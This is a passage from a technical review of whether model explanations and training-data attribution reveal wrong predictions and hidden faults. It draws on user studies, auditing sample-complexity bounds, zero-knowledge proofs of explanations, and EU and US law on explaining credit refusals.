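These studies used models for which influence functions work well. For neural networks, researchers mostly use the same procedure to grade attribution methods. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes the "brittleness test", in which researchers remove the examples that a method ranks as most helpful to a prediction, retrain the model, and check whether the prediction becomes wrong. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) removes only examples from the same class as the test case, because some methods favour that class regardless of the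 details. Both tests start from correct predictions, so neither shows whether fragile predictions are more often wrong.

Flip sets may also become less informative as datasets grow. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that generative models' outputs depended less on individual training items when the training set was larger. A prediction that no small set can flip may just come from a model trained on a lot of data, all of which may share the same fault.

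### Can explanations reveal wrong predictions?

Schulam and Saria ended their paper by suggesting that methods such as LIME might inspire further reliability criteria. Three obvious candidates are local fidelity, the stability of the explanation, and agreement between explanation methods. There seems to be little direct evidence that any of them predicts errors, and a simple case shows why they might not.

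Suppose the bank's model is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. LIME's linear surrogate then matches it perfectly near every applicant. The gradient is the same everywhere, so small changes to the application don't affect it. SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly if they use the same baseline. All three candidate checks therefore give right and wrong predictions alike the best possible score.

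For other models, these measures mostly reflect how much the model curves or combines features near the input. Sharp curvature could be a useful warning if it comes from fitting noise, but the model could also curve sharply because the true relationship does, for example where a legal age limit changes what an applicant can borrow. Some of the variation also comes from the explanation method rather than the model, such as that from LIME's random sampling.

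The closest evidence comes from Pereira and colleagues, who compared cases that three models all got right with cases that all three got wrong. This contrast should have made any link between faithful explanations and correct predictions easy to see. But KernelSHAP's explanations were only slightly more faithful for the right cases, and LIME's highest average faithfulness was for wrong cases. These are averages over groups of models, so they don't rule out a weak relationship within one model.

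Instability in the explanation across retrained models is more promising, because it can show that the training data leave something undetermined. But what is undetermined doesn't always affect the prediction. In the earlier example of debt recorded twice, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ have different explanations for an applicant with (1, 1) but make the same prediction. Their predictions differ only if the two entries conflict, as in (0, 1). The local ensemble score distinguishes these cases, with a value of 0 for (1, 1) and 0.71 for (0, 1). An auditor deciding whether to trust a prediction therefore learns more from how much the prediction varies across models than from how much the explanation varies.

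Some systems already use separate methods to detect failures and to trace their causes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) detects when a robot is about to fail by looking for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress on its task. It then uses influence functions to trace the failure to the human demonstrations the robot learned from.

A bank could test a reliability score on past applicants whose outcomes it knows. The score is worth using if it separates wrong predictions from right ones more accurately than the model's predicted probability does, both overall and for applicants unlike most of those in the training data.

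## Do these methods help people find faults in models?

Explanations help people more with confirming a fault they already suspect than with finding an unsuspected one. Influence scores can help people find mislabelled training examples. But people often fail to reject a model that relies on an irrelevant feature, even when they are shown explanations. In trials with professional fraud analysts, feature attributions did not significantly improve decisions.

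### Mislabelled training data

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested whether influence scores could tell a reviewer which labels to check first. They took 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression model on the result. They then simulated a reviewer who checks emails one by one and corrects any flipped label. They ordered the emails by self-influence, which is each email's estimated influence on its own loss:

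self-influence of z = (1/n) ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A training email's influence on its own loss is roughly how much that loss would rise if we deleted the email and retrained the model. This influence tends to be large for a mislabelled email, because the other emails point to the opposite label. Over 40 repeats, checking the emails with the largest influence first repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest losses or checking at random.

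Self-influence needs to do better than checking the emails with the highest loss first, because that method doesn't need the Hessian. In logistic regression, the loss depends only on p, the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label. Self-influence is (1/n) · p² · (xᵀH⁻¹x), and the last factor is large for emails with unusual words.

Suppose two emails both have the wrong label. One uses ordinary words, with p = 0.9 and a last factor of 10. The other uses rare words, with p = 0.6 and a last factor of 40. Their losses are 2.30 and 0.92, so a reviewer who goes by loss checks the ordinary email first. Their self-influences, leaving out 1/n, are 8.1 and 14.4, so ranking by self-influence puts the rare-word email first. Few other emails contain the rare words, so the model has partly fit that email's wrong label, which lowers its loss.

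A correctly labeled email with rare words can also have high self-influence, so a person still has to check the label. Randomly flipped labels are an easy kind of error to find. If a bank recorded every late repayment at one branch as a default, those records would be consistent with one another and might not stand out.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried using self-influence to find mislabelled photographs of birds and dogs. Across 50 mislabelled images, a reviewer would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find each one, compared with about 50% when checking at random. They consider this result promising but preliminary.

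Feature attributions were less useful for this. The same team trained a network with an image's correct label and again with a wrong one, then compared the two attribution maps. Their scores on the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods tested. A map shows which pixels matter to the model, and those pixels can be the same whether the model has learned to call the animal a bird or a dog.

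Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *INFFEED*, used influence scores to reduce the human work of labelling texts for hate speech, sarcasm and similar features. They trained a model on human-labelled texts, used it to label many more, and trained a second model on those machine labels. People then checked only the texts whose influence made predictions on held-out examples worse, and the process repeated until no such texts remained. People had to check only about one text in 1,000, and the final model performed almost as well as one trained entirely on human labels. Since so few corrections were enough, most of the machine labels must have been good enough to train on. A weaker labelling model might leave people with much more to check.

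They also replaced some human labels with the majority or weighted vote of the most influential training examples. On one hate speech dataset, weighted voting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.622 to 0.653. But people disagree about what counts as hate speech, so a better score doesn't prove that any particular human label was wrong.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

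A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of X-ray scanner.

In the 2020 study, the researchers created such a fault by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy. The researchers compared its attribution maps with an ideal map that marks only the background. Thirteen of 15 methods had similarity scores between 0.44 and 0.70, so their maps did point to the background. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did well in the ROAR tests, scored below 0.08. But VarGrad had the highest score, 0.98, on a second standard,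 which adjusts the ideal map using the method's own attributions for an empty background.

The 2022 study used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. The researchers linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to images without it switched more than 85% of predictions to the linked class, and sound if each signal switched fewer than 10%. The table shows how closely attribution maps for images with a tag resembled a map that marks only the tag.

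| Task | Gradient, faulty model | Gradient, sound model | Integrated gradients, faulty model | Integrated gradients, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag even for models that did not rely on it. On dog photographs, the gradient map suggested reliance on the tag more strongly for the sound model than for the faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. For blurred backgrounds, the faulty models' scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps largely missed this fault even though the researchers knew where to look.

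An auditor who suspects the tag can test it more directly by pasting it onto other images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to decide which models were faulty, and it requires only queries to the model.

Influence scores can then show where the shortcut came from. In a small 2020 test, 91% of the most influential training images for a picture with a spurious background also had such a background. This is stronger evidence if those backgrounds were rare in the training set. In a 2022 test, the share of top-ranked images with the spurious signal was also higher for faulty models, although the researchers computed influence for a simpler model that imitated the network.

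A reviewer can see this pattern only by starting from an image that contains the signal. The ranking can also be falsely reassuring, because in faulty models more of the top-ranked images belonged to the same class as the image under review. A reviewer could easily take this as a sign that the model had learned the class well.

### Discovering an unsuspected shortcut

Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps with the sound model's and found similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42, which they mostly class as weak similarity. The maps differed, but an auditor usually has no sound model for comparison. Two sound models trained with different random seeds can also produce different explanations.

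The 2020 study included a test with 54 people, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells models for recognizing dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether each model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

Participants clearly rejected models trained on random labels and models with a randomized output layer, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds was harder to detect because its test images had the same backgrounds as its training images. Its average rating was 2.35 with gradients and 1.98 with SmoothGrad, compared with 3.88 and 3.77 for the sound model. With integrated gradients, it was rated higher than the sound model, at 3.05 compared with 2.81. Everyone saw explanations, so the study can't show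 how people would have judged the models without them.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, and added a control group that saw only predictions. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. The table shows median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

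| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training images also lowered the rating of the sound model by the same amount, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general. Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Someone has to name a concept before TCAV can test it, so TCAV can confirm a suspicion but won't alert people to a concept nobody has tested.

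Both studies are several years old and used image networks that are small by current standards. Researchers have since looked for faults in language models, but Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence (2026) also starts from a trait that someone has chosen to look for.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Koh and Liang describe a case in which influence scores could have led someone to a fault they didn't already suspect. They trained a logistic regression model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children under 10, three of whom returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

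Influence scores for one misclassified child revealed the problem. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned to the hospital helped the prediction, and the other three hurt it. A reviewer who had not thought about age beforehand could have noticed from this list that all four were children. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

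This is a single constructed example with a model for which influence functions work well. The researchers also started from a prediction they knew was wrong. A hospital that does not yet know whether a child will return would need another reason to check that child's prediction. The density checks discussed earlier are meant to provide one, although RUE fails when there are no similar records.

Attribution maps can hide the same kind of fault. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues made gradient maps for small pictures of clothing using two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits, which gave it no basis for classifying clothes. The maps had a similarity score of 0.70, so they would look fairly alike to a person, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001. Both maps probably showed the garment's outline and differed in details too fine to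 notice.

In the test with dog breeds, participants did reject a model that was given breeds absent from its training data, but mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. They made little use of the maps. People who knew less about dogs might not have noticed the errors.

### Better decisions or only more confidence?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) provided early evidence that explanations might not help people. In its experiments with apartment prices, people struggled to find the mistakes of linear models even when they could see the coefficients, according to the summary by Adebayo and colleagues. This is discouraging because the coefficients of a linear model describe it exactly.

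*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on a real job. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a retailer's model was unsure about, half of which were fraudulent. Their accuracy was 62.0% when they saw only the purchase details and 51.0% when they also saw the model's risk score, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models, raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

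*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) followed up with the same analysts and a more realistic task. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's own data, and analysts could refer a case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with a missed fraud costing nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate purchase of the same value. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

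| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Also TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

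The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts who used LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss, because they missed more fraud than those with the score alone. None of the differences in revenue between the real explanations and the score alone was statistically significant.

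Analysts did feel more confident with the real explanations. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Some of this increase could have come from practice, since they saw the score first and the explanations later. But with the fake explanations, confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. So the analysts seem to have recognized that the fake explanations were poor, even though this didn't change how well they decided.

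These results come from only three analysts and one type of fraud, so they may not apply to other jobs. The analysts may also have already known how to spot the signals that the model used, in which case explanations would add little. A positive result can be just as hard to interpret. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which five anaesthesiologists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen when they had a model with SHAP explanations. Nobody tested them with the model but without explanations, so the benefit may have come entirely from the model's predictions.

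### Explanations built from impossible network traffic

Explanations can also mislead analysts because the method queries the model on inputs that could never occur. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that detect attacks on computer networks. In network traffic, a record's longest packet can't be shorter than its average packet, and markers that belong to TCP, a common communication protocol, can't appear in traffic that uses a different one. LIME's altered copies of a record can break both rules, so its scores may depend on how the model treats impossible traffic.

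The researchers wrote the rules down and changed each explanation method to take them into account. Their version of LIME draws protocols and other categories from real traffic, alters the numerical features, corrects any values that break the rules, and then fits the usual linear surrogate. They compared it with standard LIME on 12 combinations of four datasets and three types of model.

In six of the 12, repeated runs of standard LIME always gave the same top features. With the new version, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. Anyone who took repeatability as a sign of quality would have trusted the standard explanations too much. But the lower overlap doesn't show that the new explanations are more accurate. The researchers changed the sampling and added the repairs at the same time, and noisier sampling alone could reduce the overlap.

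The switch also changed the results of a deletion test, which replaces features with averages and correlates their scores with the resulting changes in output. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07. The new explanations may be worse, or the test may be flawed, because replacing features with averages can also produce impossible traffic.

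The researchers ran a more informative test with a known answer. They altered some features of traffic records to fool the classifier, then checked whether the explanations ranked those features highly. Standard LIME's top-ranked feature was an altered one 6.4% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the new version. For the top three features, recovery rose from 20.0% to 38.4%. This is better evidence that domain knowledge improves explanations, although an analyst who checked only the top three features would still miss most of the alterations. The researchers did not test whether the new explanations help analysts.

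However, El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that a method that uses only possible inputs, meaning those that satisfy the rules, gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on those inputs. In the earlier example of a debt recorded twice, such a method could not distinguish the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ if a rule required the two entries to match. If a clerical error later made an applicant's entries differ, the explanation could not show which one the bank's model had used.

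## Can an outside auditor verify explanations that a company provides?

An auditor who sees only a company's decisions and explanations usually can't verify the explanations, because most of them apply to so few people that the auditor will rarely find anyone else to test them on. An auditor who can choose the queries or inspect the model can check much more. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company computed an explanation the way it said it did, but not that the explanation is a good one. EU and US law require some companies to explain their decisions but don't specify how to verify the explanations.

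### The conflict of interest

A developer debugging a model wants explanations that reveal its faults, but a bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to hide its model's faults, because the applicant could use the explanation to challenge the refusal. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such disputes.

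The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and any reference data, and each choice can change the explanation. On diabetes data, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations for the two models even when their predictions matched. On German credit data, they found over 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". A bank could pick the one that is hardest to contest without saying anything false. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be deliberately manipulated.

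Someone who explains many decisions to the same people has a reason to be honest, because those people will stop trusting anyone they catch lying. But a refused applicant typically gets one explanation and has no way to test it.

### Local loss, explainability loss and locality

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask what an auditor can learn from a random sample of n people, given the model's decision and the company's explanation for each person. As before, each explanation has a region Rₓ around person x and a simple classifier gₓ that should match the model f there. With Anchors, for example, the region contains everyone who satisfies the rule, and the classifier gives them all the same decision.

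They define three quantities:

- **Local loss** is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation and the model disagree: ℓ(x) = Pr[ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ ].
- **Explainability loss** is the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses: L(γ) = Pr[ ℓ(x) ≥ γ ].
- **Locality**, written λ, is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

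If γ is 0.1 and 5% of applicants receive a rule that is wrong about at least a tenth of the people it covers, the explainability loss is 0.05. The average of the local losses, by contrast, could be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

The auditor has to produce an estimate A of the explainability loss that satisfies

L(γ(1 + ε₁)) − ε₂ ≤ A ≤ L(γ(1 − ε₁)) + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ is the tolerance for the estimate itself.

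### How many examples does the auditor need?

The lower bound says that, for any auditor and any λ, there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

n ≤ c₀ / [ max(ε₁, ε₂) · λ^(1 − c₁ max(ε₁, ε₂)) ]

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed positive constants. The theorem assumes that ε₁ and ε₂ are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and λ is below ε₂². It holds for almost any distribution of data, provided that, roughly speaking, at least one feature varies continuously.

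The upper bound says that there is an auditor who succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ with no more than

Õ( 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) )

examples, where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. This auditor splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations given to the other. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so an audit needs about ten times as many examples if the regions are a tenth of the size.

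Suppose an explanation's region contains one millionth of the population. An auditor needs a million random examples to expect one inside it, and even then there is a 37% chance of finding none. If the bank shares 50,000 past applications, the expected number in the region is 0.05. Estimating the local loss takes many examples in the region. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, the second term of the upper bound is 10 billion.

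Weak evidence from many regions cannot always replace strong evidence about each one. In one scenario, every explanation is wrong about half of the other people in its region. In another, half of the explanations are right about everyone else in their region and half are wrong about everyone else. With γ at 0.3, the explainability loss is 1 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second. But an auditor who sees only one other person per region finds a disagreement half the time in both, so telling them apart requires seeing at least two other people in the same region.

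The proof constructs harder scenarios, in which the auditor learns nothing even from a number of people proportional to 1/ε in one region, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances. The explainability loss is about 1/2 in one scenario and 1/2 + 4ε₂ in the other, so no estimate is acceptable for both. In at least 5/6 of samples, each scenario still has a probability of at least 2/5 given the data. The auditor is therefore wrong with probability at least 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/3.

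The exponent on λ is slightly below 1 because several people can land in the same region by chance. If the regions divide the population into a million equal parts, a random sample of about 1,200 people has an even chance of including two from the same region, as in the birthday problem. As the number of people the auditor needs in one region grows, such coincidences become rarer, and the number of examples required approaches the order of 1/λ.

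The lower bound concerns the worst case, so some explanations with small regions may be easier to audit. The constants in the proof are also small, so for a region with a millionth of the population, the theorem rules out only samples far smaller than a million.

### How small are the regions in practice?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse data that have d features and lie on three concentric spheres, with a third of the data on each. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. They consider explanations that consist of a ball and a linear classifier, and they interpret gradients as explanations of this kind. For any point on the outer sphere, such an explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. That is at most one data point in 1.6 million with 14 features, and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

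They expect explanations of real images to cover similarly tiny regions, but they base this on how the methods work, not on measurements. Rules for tabular data can be much broader. In the earlier scorecard, the rule "missed payment and high debt" covered 25% of inputs, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 250 people to test it on.

The bounds don't apply to SHAP. Its explanations don't include a region or a classifier, so the auditor can't test one applicant's values on other applicants. If the bank discloses the score and the baseline output, the auditor can check that the values sum to the difference between them, but countless other sets of numbers would pass the same check.

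### What would more access allow?

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random decisions and explanations | Rules that cover many people | Explanations with small regions, and SHAP values |
| Chosen queries | Any stated region, and specific "what if" claims | Whether the answers come from the model in use |
| Parameters | Whether the stated method gives the stated explanation | Which training examples mattered |
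| Parameters, training data and training procedure | Influence scores, and the effect of retraining | Often little, but the checks may take too much computation |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the company ran the stated method on a fixed model | Whether the explanation is faithful |

An auditor who can choose queries can place them all inside one region instead of waiting for people to land there by chance. About 740 such queries are enough to estimate the local loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. But the auditor must know what realistic applicants in that region look like, and the company must answer with the model it really uses. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's internals was decisive for checking that the company did so.

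Explanations can also speed up an audit of the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model uses a feature such as age. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of applicants who differ only in age. If age changes the decision for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

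With a linear model, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show an auditor whether the model uses a feature, provided it gives the closest input with the opposite decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone for whom 3a + 4b exceeds 10, where a is missed payments and b is debt, and an applicant has a = 2 and b = 3. The shortest path to the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the closest approved input is a = 1.04 and b = 1.72, with the applicant's age unchanged. The auditor can conclude from the unchanged age that age has no weight in the model.

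Other explanations help less. For decision trees, if each explanation is the path the applicant takes through the tree, the number of queries the auditor needs can grow with the size of the tree. Anchors may not reduce the number of queries at all in the worst case, though typical anchors reduced it substantially in experiments with linear models.

These results assume that the company's explanations are truthful. An auditor can use one more query to confirm that the counterfactual input gets a different decision, but not that it is the closest such input. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise auditors who can query a model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination across many applicants, but for a single refusal, the auditor can use the same access to test the stated reason.

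An auditor who has the model's parameters can rerun the explanation method with the bank's settings and compare the results. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks, which would let an auditor reject a stated value that falls outside them. But as Bordt and colleagues point out, even an auditor with full access can't determine which of several reasonable methods or settings is right. The auditor also can't show that the bank's model was the only reasonable choice, and retraining can change the stated reason for a refusal.

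### Verifying influence scores

To check influence scores, an auditor needs the training examples, the model's architecture and parameters, the loss, and enough computing power to multiply by the inverse Hessian. To compare the scores with the results of retraining, the auditor also needs the training procedure. An outsider rarely has all of this. A bank's training examples, for example, are other customers' financial records.

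Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, address the shortage of computing power. In their setting, the company computes a score aᵢ for each training example and predicts that the model, if retrained on any subset of the data, would output Σ aᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example i and −1 if it doesn't. The auditor can retrain the model on a few random subsets and measure the mean squared error of these predictions.

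That error is hard to judge on its own. An error of 0.22 might be the lowest any scores could achieve, or other scores might achieve 0.022. The auditor therefore also estimates the lowest achievable error, which does not require finding the scores that achieve it, and accepts the company's scores only if their error is within ε of that minimum. This takes on the order of 1/ε³ retraining runs, or 1/ε² if the company does part of the work and the auditor spot-checks it. Neither number grows with the size of the training set. By comparison, researchers once trained three million networks to compute scores of this kind for CIFAR-10.

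This guarantee is weak for a single past loan. If each random subset includes each loan with probability 1/2, the excess error equals the sum of the squared errors in the scores. With ε at 0.01, one loan's score could be off by 0.1. Deleting a loan changes its xᵢ from 1 to −1, so the predicted effect of deleting that loan on the applicant's estimated risk could be off by 0.2, which is the whole gap between the refused applicant's 0.30 and a typical approved applicant's 0.10. Keeping the error in each score within 0.01 would require an ε of 0.0001 and on the order of 100 million retraining runs.

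An honest company could also fail the test. Karchmer and colleagues note that if the company can only estimate the best scores, for example with influence functions, the auditor may reject its estimates when ε is small.

### Proving that an explanation was computed as stated

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data they used. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply such proofs to LIME, so that a bank can keep its model secret and still prove how it computed an explanation:

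1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's parameters. This is a string that reveals nothing about them but prevents the bank from switching to different ones later.
2. The applicant sends the application and a random number. The bank combines this with a secret random number that it committed to in advance, so neither side controls LIME's random sample.
3. The bank returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
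4. The applicant checks the proof.

A valid proof shows that the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and that it followed the agreed version of LIME. Repeating every step of LIME inside the proof would take too much computation, so the proof shows that the bank's surrogate coefficients are close to the best possible ones without solving for them again.

In tests on three standard datasets, including two on credit, generating a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. However, the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had only five or six trees. LIME also used only 300 altered copies of the input per explanation, when it typically uses thousands. Proofs for larger models or more copies would take longer.

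The proof also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. It is valid even if LIME's linear surrogate fits the model poorly. The bank also chooses LIME's settings, although once it commits to them, it can't change them for a particular applicant.

The proof also doesn't help if the bank trained the model to produce misleading explanations. Ruling that out would require a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops proofs of training for XGBoost, a widely used type of boosted-tree model.

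*ZK-Value* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to scores for training examples. The scores depend on how many training examples fall into the same groups as a test case, not on a trained model's parameters. A valid proof would therefore show that the company calculated the scores correctly from its data, but it would not show which past loans influenced the company's model.

### What the law requires

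In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

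If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. An authority could therefore see more than the applicant. But the ruling doesn't prescribe an explanation method or a test for whether an explanation is true.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that significantly affect a person, even if a human made the final choice, unless EU law already provides the same right. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the right covers loan refusals.

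The start date of this right is unclear. Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several sections on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, but it did not postpone Article 86. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. A bank could therefore argue that its model does not count as high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 does not yet apply to it.

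The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A bank that keeps its current model might therefore not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models and systems that are part of very large online platforms, so they would not normally apply to a bank's credit model.

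In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell them that they can request those reasons. Under its official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so they must be faithful to the model that made the decision. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

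The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender using a credit score can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history:

| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for credit history | Largest shortfall |
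|---|---|---|---|
| People who barely passed | 15 | 22 | Credit history, by 10 |
| All applicants | 30 | 24 | Income, by 20 |

The lender can lawfully put either factor first. The applicant receives a short list of reasons and has no right to query the model, so they cannot tell whether the other comparison would have changed the order or whether the model used those factors at all.
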